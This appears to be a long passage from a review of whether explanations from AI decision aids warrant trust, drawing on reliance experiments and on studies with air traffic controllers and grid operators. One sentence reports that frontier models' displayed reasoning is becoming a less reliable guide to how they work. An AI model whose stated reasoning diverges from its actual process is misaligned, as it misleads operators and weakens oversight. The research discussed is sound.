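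A simulator can produce 3,000 storms in much less than 250 years. If the assistant handles all of them, its failure rate in simulated storms is probably below 0.1%. Real storms may differ too much for that rate to apply to them, and the simulator may leave out a combination of faults that nobody thought of. But simulation is the only practical way to get a large sample of dangerous events without waiting for them, so the case for trusting an unexplained system in a storm depends heavily on the quality of the simulator.

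The bound also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the assistant fails in 20% of storm cases and never at other times. In a year with 12 storm cases, it would have about a 7% chance of never failing. If the next year brought 60 storm cases, it would probably fail about 12 times, even though the assistant itself hadn't changed.

A company may also connect a large wind farm, retire a power plant or install a new version of the assistant. The old recommendations are then no longer a random sample of the kind the system will make, so strictly speaking the sample size n goes back to zero. In practice, a new transformer at one substation wouldn't justify discarding years of experience. But deciding how much of the record still counts requires some idea of what the system's success depended on, and the record alone doesn't provide that.

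The answer to Baron's question therefore differs between ordinary days and storms. For ordinary days, a year of good recommendations may well be the sound inductive basis that Robertson mentions, but for storms it isn't. This is a weaker conclusion than Fan's, because enough realistic tests could in principle supply the missing evidence. Human dispatchers have a similarly thin record, since they don't see many severe storms either. But they can work out from the physics of the grid what a switch will do in a situation they have never met, and colleagues can question them about their reasoning.

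### When an explanation adds warrant

When the assistant's record is limited, an explanation could justify trust that the record alone does not. Suppose the explanation showed that the assistant recommends switches by calculating the flow on every line from current measurements. The same calculation works in calm weather and in a storm, so success in one would be some evidence of success in the other. If the explanation instead showed that the assistant had learned which switches were usually made in October, the operator would have good reason not to rely on it in January.

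An explanation can help an operator decide when to trust an assistant only if it is faithful to how the assistant works. An assistant might base its recommendations on the month but come with a convincing explanation about power flow. The operator would then extend their trust to January for a false reason, and would be worse off than with no explanation.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is difficult because there is usually no independent account of how the system reached its output. If engineers had one, they wouldn't need the explanation. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem and propose a two-stage test of whether explanations are consistent instead.

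The first stage tests each explanation method separately. Let z₁ and z₂ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the system's output, and let X(z) be the explanation that the method gives for case z. The method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

- if z₁ and z₂ are close, X(z₁) and X(z₂) should be close
- if z₁ and z₂ are far apart, X(z₁) and X(z₂) should be far apart

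People have to choose how close is close enough for the purpose at hand. Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of the second condition, which allows a small probability that two very different cases get the same explanation, since they may sometimes deserve it.

The second stage compares methods that pass the first. Methods with the same goal, such as explaining a single decision, should agree about the same case, but they should not agree "blindly" by giving matching explanations for cases that have little in common. Schuster and Boge take this reasoning from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it.

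For the overloaded line, an engineer could lower the wind power value in the input by one megawatt and check that the list of influential measurements stays nearly the same. The engineer could also find a case where the assistant recommends something completely different and check that the list changes. SHAP and LIME should rank roughly the same measurements highest.

Popular methods often fail such tests. In one study that Schuster and Boge cite, researchers made heat maps for trained image-recognition networks and for networks of the same design with random settings. The heat maps were very similar, so most of the methods can't have been showing what the networks had learned. In another study, adding a constant to the input left the network's prediction unchanged but altered several kinds of heat map. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of explaining opaque models after the fact, found nearly identical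 heat maps for two very different predictions. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed with each other.

The disagreement between SHAP and LIME is the least serious of these results and is easier to explain than the heat maps of untrained networks. SHAP and LIME measure slightly different things, so both could be right. But an operator who sees only one of the two lists can't tell how much it depends on the choice of method.

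Passing the tests doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since, as Schuster and Boge say, several methods could all be consistently wrong. They have shown that failing is a reason for doubt, but leave it to future experiments, on models whose workings the researchers already know, to find out how often explanations that pass are correct. Until somebody runs such experiments on systems like those in control rooms, the tests are better at ruling out bad explanations than at identifying good ones.

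Written reasoning from language models raises the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the reasoning that frontier models display is becoming a less reliable guide to how they solve problems.

An operator must also be able to use the explanation, and this can conflict with faithfulness. The most faithful explanation of a neural network is a complete description of it, which nobody could take in, and any shorter explanation leaves something out. Schuster and Boge quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who describes the task as minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its difference from the real model. LIME's formula balances the same two quantities. Schuster and Boge suggest that engineers looking for faults need more detail, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction usually does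 better with an explanation they can understand.

Giving the two kinds of explanation to different people could avoid the conflict. Engineers could spend weeks examining the assistant and report that it calculates power flows correctly but handles the loss of more than two lines poorly. The dispatcher could use that report without following the analysis behind it. The dispatcher's trust would then rest on the engineers' competence, as a patient's trust in a drug rests on the people who tested it.

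An explanation on the operator's screen has to relate to something the operator can judge. "Northern wind +0.41" may accurately reflect how the system reached its recommendation, but a dispatcher can't use it to judge whether the southern route has room. They could, however, compare "Expected flow on the southern line: 310 of 350 megawatts" with the measurements in front of them. If that comparison shows that the recommendation is sound, though, the operator no longer needs to know how the system arrived at it.

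### When explanation takes too long

Even an honest and competent explainer may fail to explain something in the time available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues this with a mathematical model that treats explanation as a search for common ground. To convey an unfamiliar idea, the explainer has to find a concept that the other person already has and that leads to it. For example, an engineer might explain a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, to a doctor by comparing it to getting several second opinions. But if the engineer starts with the mathematics, the consultation may end before they find that comparison.

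In the model, the explainer knows N concepts, of which the listener shares K. The explainer tries one concept at a time until one of them is shared. The expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts needs 100 attempts if the listener shares two of them, 30 if the listener shares nine and 10 if the listener shares twenty-nine. If the number of shared concepts stays the same, a more knowledgeable explainer needs longer. Truong and colleagues conclude that the expertise that makes an AI system valuable also makes it harder to explain.

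Each attempt also takes time, and after enough failures it is rational to give up. Suppose the explainer has 300 concepts, every possible number of shared concepts from 0 to 299 seems equally likely, and each attempt takes time worth a tenth of the value of a successful explanation. The first attempt has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to one in three, and after nine it is one in eleven, which is too low to justify another attempt. The two parties would reach this point in one case out of ten, but they share no concepts in only one case out of 300. So in 29 out of 30 abandoned explanations, they had common ground that they hadn't found.

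Truong and colleagues deliberately assume conditions that favour explanation. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. The explainer can also move from any concept to any other. Real knowledge is less connected, which would make an explanation even harder to find. They conclude that people may always have to trust some AI outputs that nobody can explain to them in time.

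In one respect, however, the model makes explanation look harder than it would be in a control room. Its explainer searches without knowing which concepts the listener shares. The developers of a grid assistant know that dispatchers understand line limits, power flows and outages, and they can spend months finding out which explanations work before anyone needs one in a hurry. Truong and colleagues suggest studying how past explanations make later ones easier.

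When an explanation fails, users can reject the output instead of trusting it, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. An operator with enough time could also simulate the switch, which would give them a reason to accept it without an explanation of how the system chose it.

Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who accept something on trust can't adapt it to new circumstances or explain it to others. They also worry that people will accept fluent but false explanations from language models and then ask for fewer real ones. They advise building systems for particular fields and letting each earn a reputation through a record that others can verify, as calculators have done.

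A grid assistant could earn such a reputation for ordinary days fairly quickly. In a severe storm, the operator may have only a short record to judge it by and no time to find an explanation they understand. Unless realistic simulations have supplied the missing evidence, trust in the recommended switch would then be unwarranted, even if the switch happened to be right. The operator would have good reason to prefer a more expensive remedy whose effects they can work out themselves, such as reducing a power plant's output.

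## Experiments on whether explanations raise trust and improve decisions

Experiments can test whether explanations raise trust and whether people then make better decisions, although whether an explanation would justify an operator's trust is partly a philosophical question. Most participants have been members of the public who judged hotel reviews, exam answers or crime maps for a small payment. Studies with professional controllers and dispatchers are much rarer. But a major advantage of laboratory experiments over a control room is that the researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it.

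### Ratings of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. Their search of three databases for computing papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust" returned 1,305 records. They dropped papers that lacked basic statistics, such as sample sizes and correlations, or used incorrect statistical methods. In the remaining 90, the average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218.

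The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Here the square is about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. If both followed a bell curve, someone in the upper half for explainability would have about a 56% chance of being in the upper half for trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

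The results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation ranges from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. A developer who adds explanations to a grid assistant therefore can't count on even the modest average correlation.

Some of this variation may arise because the studies measured different things. Some concerned data governance and ethics, and others concerned the design of user interfaces. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other thirty used interviews and observation. The last figure is puzzling because Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, and they don't explain how studies based on interviews produced correlations.

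A correlation between ratings of explanations and ratings of trust can't show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer, or people who like a system may rate it highly on everything. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of how the tool calculated the footprints, but they trusted it largely because researchers, not a company, had made it. A correlation also can't show that the trust was warranted, and Miller makes the same objection to trust ratings in general.

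People's ratings only partly predict what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. If explanations changed behaviour only by raising trust, their effect could be roughly estimated by multiplying this correlation by the one between explanations and trust. The product is about 0.08, or less than 1% of the variation in how often people follow advice. The two figures come from different studies with different questions, but the estimate suggests that explanations may have little effect on use by raising trust.

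*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect trust and decisions when people use software that predicts where crimes will happen. The participants were twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no experience of such software. Each saw the software's choice of location with no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. Among the officers, the combined explanation raised reported trust but did not improve decisions, and no kind of explanation helped either group to trust the software appropriately. The evidence for the rise in the officers' trust is weak, because only twelve of them were split across the four versions. But the result illustrates how a study that measured only reported trust could have counted the combined explanation as a success.

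### Counting right and wrong reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that look at behaviour instead. Both require people to make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again:

- relative AI reliance = (times a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) / (times the person started out wrong and the AI was right)
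- relative self-reliance = (times a person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one) / (times the person started out right and the AI was wrong)

Suppose an operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether to carry out a switch.

| Operator's first decision | System's advice | Cases | Operator's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Right in all 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Changes to the right answer in 18 |
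| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. Both measures exclude the 60 cases in which the operator and the system agreed from the start, because we can't tell whether the operator relied on the system or on their own judgement. Simple agreement rates, such as those in the speed-dating experiments of Yin and colleagues, have the weakness of including such cases.

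Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This operator made 60 correct decisions before the advice and 75 after it, but the AI alone would have made 80. The operator's reliance was therefore not appropriate by this standard, even though the advice helped.

People can easily raise either measure at the expense of the other. Those who always follow the AI score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while those who toss a coin whenever they disagree with it score 50% on both. The important comparison is between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The operator in the example followed 60% of the right advice that contradicted their first decision and 30% of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. An explanation that helps people judge advice should widen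 this gap.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. They analysed data from 199 people recruited online, who each judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Of these, 99 also saw an explanation from LIME, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict.

The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The table shows the results.

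| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after starting out wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Given these conditions, the account from Buijsman given earlier needs correcting. The AI was right on half of the reviews that participants saw, not 86%. The 72% figure covers only cases in which the participant was right and the AI wrong, so keeping their own answer was sensible. The 55.5% comes from the same participants before they saw the AI's advice, not from a separate group without AI. The experiment is therefore a poor example of people ignoring a good adviser, because someone who always followed the AI would have got 50% right, less than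 the average participant working alone.

Without explanations, people could hardly tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed it 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% rejection rate for wrong advice as a sign that these people could recognise it, but the same people rejected right advice almost as often. With highlighted words as explanations, people followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.5% of the time. The gap grew from 1.5 points to about eight, which suggests that the explanations gave people at least some help in judging the advice.

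The evidence for this benefit is modest. The increase in following correct advice was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. The change in accuracy from before the advice to after it did differ (p = 0.02), but only by four percentage points, and the group with explanations had started out slightly less accurate.

The result for trust is stronger evidence against the four-step argument. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not increase their trust in the AI. If the benefit is real, it came from something other than trust. The highlighted words may have pointed people to parts of the review they had overlooked.

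### Following all advice more often

Many other experiments have found that explanations make people follow advice more often, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had reported better decisions with explanations only in tasks where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the two together. In such tasks, anything that makes people accept more advice will tend to help them. If an explanation leads someone to accept ten more recommendations regardless of their quality, about nine will be right when the AI is 90% accurate, but only about five when it is 50% accurate.

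Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

Later results were mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list ten tests of explanations from five studies, including the one by Bansal and colleagues. Explanations improved reliance in three tests, made it worse in three and had no effect in four. The type of explanation doesn't fully account for these differences. Showing which inputs mattered most for a single output improved reliance in two of the studies, made it worse in two others and had no effect in the fifth.

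Several newer experiments, some with language models, report results close to those of Bansal and colleagues:

- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. Explanations that showed similar examples made people follow right advice more often than explanations that listed influential inputs. But people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.
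- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations led people to rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and people distinguished right from wrong predictions best when they saw no explanation.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by between two and four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

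*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the best overall estimate of how explanations affect decisions. It is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but that difference includes the benefit of the advice as well as the explanations. People who had advice with explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

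A gain of 0.09 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The true gain may be smaller, because the gains were larger in studies more prone to bias. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

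Haag found no significant difference between explanations that list influential inputs, explanations that use examples, and explanations that use counterfactuals. Leaving out the five most extreme results barely changed the average effect, so a few unusual studies did not drive it. The average is near zero, but explanations could still help in some tasks and do harm in others. The meta-analysis also measures only the number of right decisions. One kind of explanation could raise that number by preventing overreliance and another could raise it equally by preventing underreliance, and in a control room those two errors can have very different consequences.

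### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models make it easy to supply fluent explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers to problems from the very difficult entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school and knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they couldn't easily check the answers.

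Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right and four wrong. Their task was to judge whether each answer was right, and every correct judgement earned them 25 cents. Palod and colleagues randomly divided them into five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace, meaning the text that the model produced before answering
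- the answer and a short summary of the trace
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

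| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

One can check the share of wrong answers accepted against two other figures in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong,

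wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For people who saw only the answer, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53%. The formula gives 58% for the one-sided explanation, 55% for the full trace, 52% for the summary and 47% for the two-sided explanation, all within about one percentage point of the figures in the table.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation helped people, on average, to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by four. These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative"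 because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. In fact, false trust was highest in the group that saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject can't judge a bare answer. But the figure also depends on how many right answers people accept. In this experiment, false trust is the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the sum of that share and the share of right answers accepted:

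54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%

An explanation can therefore lower false trust while making people accept more wrong answers, as long as acceptance of right answers rises by a larger proportion. The one-sided explanation had this effect. For infrastructure, the share of wrong answers accepted usually matters more than false trust, since every wrong switching action can do damage, however many right ones the operator also accepts.

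Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the one that saw two-sided explanations, so they did not test whether a one-sided explanation or a trace was worse than no explanation. Two of the tests on people's judgements gave significant results. The two-sided group judged answers more accurately than the group that saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and it accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). It also accepted fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group (46.9% against 54.2%), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Each result comes from a set of four comparisons, and neither significant result meets the threshold of p < 0.0125 that a common correction for four tests would require.

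The sample is too small for finer distinctions, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The difference between 54.2% with no explanation and 58.0% with a one-sided one has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 points lower to 18 points higher. Detecting a true difference of that size reliably would take more than 600 people in each group. The experiment offers some evidence that people reject more wrong answers when an explanation gives both sides than when it gives only one, but it doesn't show that one-sided explanations are worse than none.

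People rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the full trace in only 56.5%. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation after the answer had been given, while the trace at least came from the model that gave the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and their judgements were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. A muddled trace seems to have served as a warning, since most of the answers that followed one were wrong. A developer who tidied up explanations until users liked them might remove that warning.

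People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw no explanation and 62% when they saw both sides. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 47% correctly with no explanation and 64% with both sides. These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the figures are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a novice will also help an expert.

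### Designs that reduce overreliance

Two-sided explanations are promising partly because a language model's explanation otherwise gives only the reasons for its answer. But the reasons against an answer are useful only if they are specific to it. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer were mistakes that somebody could make with such a problem, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, with no sign that the AI had made any of them. The equivalent for the overloaded line would be a warning that "the power flow calculation may contain errors", which is true of every recommendation. A warning that the reading from the southern line is twenty minutes old would give the operator something to check.

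Other information can have a similar effect. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources, and inconsistencies within the explanation, made them rely less on wrong answers. This is another reason not to edit inconsistencies out of explanations, though it hardly justifies adding them on purpose.

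Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. This is one of the simplest "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that such functions can reduce overreliance. But people who decide first also become attached to their answer. All of Schemmer and colleagues' participants decided first, and when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they rejected the advice 61% of the time, even with explanations.

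Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, saw this attachment to one's own answer in experienced trivia players. In their tournaments, 23 players worked in teams, agreed on an answer, and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Teams using the AI systems did better than either the people or the systems alone. They failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where they could have gained from one, and let a wrong suggestion replace their right answer in 1.7%. But when one of the AI systems repeated the team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to adopt a right suggestion rose to 64.5%, and strong teams were especially prone to this mistake.

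Since everyone in both experiments decided before seeing the advice, neither can show how the same people would have done if they had seen it from the start. Palod and colleagues also mention a study by Bo and colleagues that tried several ways of improving reliance on language models. These reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, so people presumably rejected more right advice as well. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to reject right advice compared with accepting wrong advice. An operator who rejects a good recommendation to switch may still be able to reduce a power plant's output, which costs some money, but if no other remedy is available, the line may be lost.

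Showing the system's confidence is a simpler measure, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice, while written explanations did not. In the trivia tournaments, however, picking the more confident answer was little better than chance when people and AI disagreed, which is when operators would most need the scores.

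The largest reductions in overreliance have come from explanations that make an error easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, and predicts that they will check more when an explanation reduces that effort or when being right pays more. One of its experiments compared a prediction alone with several kinds of explanation, including written text, highlighting and a version that made any mistake obvious. Overreliance fell to zero only with the version that made mistakes obvious. The paper calls for a test with more participants, but the result makes sense, since people are unlikely to accept advice they can see is wrong.

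The trivia tournaments had a similar result. People abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign these explanations at random, so the AI systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. They also found that coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer than superficial features such as quotations, but people trusted explanations for those features, so a citation helps only if people compare it with the question.

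By this standard, a diagram of the expected flow on every line would help the operator of the overloaded line more than a list of influential measurements, provided the flows came from a reliable simulation and not from the system that recommended the switch.

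## Studies with controllers and operators of infrastructure

Studies with people who run infrastructure rarely count how often those people accept wrong advice from AI. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on how people work with AI in industries where a failure can kill, and found that researchers mostly measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

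Nine studies come from air traffic control, airline cockpits, a grid control room and network security. Four recorded people's decisions, and three relied on observation and conversation. The other two recorded only ratings, workload or how well people could use a tool. Only one study both compared explanations with no explanation and tested people on a known number of wrong verdicts, and its participants were not operators.

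### A heat map for air traffic controllers

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The participants were 11 experts with an average of 15 years' experience, most of them now instructors, and 10 students about to start work at a control centre.

The task was to keep aircraft from coming too close to one another. An algorithm tried many route changes and chose one that avoided conflicts with few instructions and little extra distance. The plain version, called the "black box" in the study, showed the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other version used a heat map of the routes the algorithm had tried. Green areas were safe for an aircraft to fly through, and red areas would bring it within seven nautical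 miles of another. For example, a controller could see whether an aircraft could have turned left when the algorithm recommended a right turn.

This explanation showed what would happen on other routes, which a controller can judge much better than a heat map of the system's inputs.

Each participant used both versions, and the analysis covers one scenario with each version. Cartocci and colleagues estimated workload from brain signals and asked participants to rate the system.

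| Measure | Heat map compared with black box | p |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain signals | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the system | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain signals | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on own work | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The evidence for the first two effects is weak because neither would remain significant after the usual correction for four tests. Cartocci and colleagues call the results exploratory.

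They suggest that such displays could bring "fewer errors and quicker decision-making", but measured neither. In interviews, participants thought the black box helped them resolve conflicts faster.

The experts' interview answers also fit poorly with the ratings. Experts came to favour the black box because they feared the heat map would clutter the screen, hide critical information and narrow their attention. Yet they said they needed more explainability before they could trust such a tool. These views are compatible if experts want to understand the algorithm before they use it but don't want the explanation on the screen while they handle live traffic. Participants considered the heat map more useful for training and planning than for live operations.

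Cartocci and colleagues also describe earlier research that found explanations most valuable when controllers disagree with the advice or must document a decision. When the advice matches what the controller already intended to do, an explanation is often unnecessary and may add to the controller's workload.

### Advice that controllers would have given themselves

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that propose instructions for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two of these agents manage simulated traffic. One, Hawk, followed rules and decided one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimised complete plans for many aircraft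 at once.

The display highlighted the "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limited what the agent could safely do with a given aircraft. For Falcon it also showed the planned routes. The controllers used this information to find faults. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up. The controllers noticed that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, it would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum separation between aircraft at similar heights.

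In another case, the controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They considered this over-controlling.

The explanations therefore gave controllers reasons to trust the agents less. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't meet their professional standards. Controllers also became more negative about an agent as they saw it repeat a mistake. Procter and colleagues call transparency an essential foundation for trust, but every controller saw the explanations, so the study can't show how much they would have trusted the agents without them. They also don't report how many controllers took part.

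The European project MAHALO varied both how advice was explained and how closely it matched a controller's own habits. In simulations with 36 working air traffic controllers in two countries, machine-learning software proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. The proposals were based on the individual controller's habits, the group's average or an optimised model. The screen showed a basic line drawing, a fuller diagram, or that diagram with text.

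Controllers responded more positively to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. The more detailed displays had no overall effect, but their effect varied with how well the advice matched the controller's style. This is the most direct evidence from working controllers that explaining advice may make them less likely to accept it than giving advice they already agree with.

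Accepting familiar advice has a drawback for safety, because software that imitates a controller may miss the same problems the controller does. The same risk arose in Lu and Yin's experiment. Still, a controller's habits reflect years of training, so advice that departs from them may well be worse.

### Learning a tool's weak spots

Controllers already use software that predicts conflicts, and they have learned when to doubt it. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed simulator training and work in two British operations rooms, and talked with instructors and 12 controllers.

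One controller described a tool that flooded the screen with possible conflicts whenever an aircraft was due to climb. At least half were never real, and controllers had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another controller thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but knew of situations that called for caution because they had "been caught out here before".

Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of "trust contours", with regions where a tool deserves more or less trust. They argue that a tool needn't be perfectly dependable to be useful, as long as controllers know where it is weak and how to work around those weaknesses. This is close to appropriate reliance, because the controllers vary how much they trust different warnings.

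The controllers learned the contours from experience and from one another. British controllers work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern. Members observe how others use a tool, ask why and pass on tips. They also learn whose judgement they can rely on, which matters when an aircraft crosses between two controllers' sectors, because the two must agree on its height and heading and the first must deliver it as agreed.

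The study relies on what controllers did and said, and it didn't check whether the warnings they ignored were false. It also found that watches differ in how they use the same equipment. Experience alone would probably not produce such differences, so some of what a watch believes about a tool may be custom. Controllers could pass on mistaken beliefs in the same way as useful tips.

Learning from experience works well for conflict warnings because controllers see many of them and soon find out whether the aircraft would have come too close. Severe storms are too rare for grid operators to learn about an assistant this way. Procter and Rouncefield expect explanations to help controllers connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that cause it. Such explanations could speed up learning, but the study observed existing tools and didn't test this.

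### GridOptions

GridOptions is one of the first AI decision aids in the control room of a transmission grid. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses it to plan for overloads up to 24 hours ahead. The tool recommends several strategies, but the operator makes every decision and arranges the switching.

An operator starts with a table showing what will happen if nobody acts, and looks for hours when lines would be overloaded. They can then add the tool's strategies to the table, compare how heavily each would load particular parts of the grid, and open a drawing of the substation to see which switches to change.

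The design follows "evaluative AI", Miller's proposal that software should give evidence for and against several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues state that this "mitigates issues of over and under-reliance". This is plausible because an operator with several options can't simply say yes, but they don't test it in their paper.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. In the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the right table, and filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI tools. Three later did some more open-ended tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

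| Measure | Operators | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

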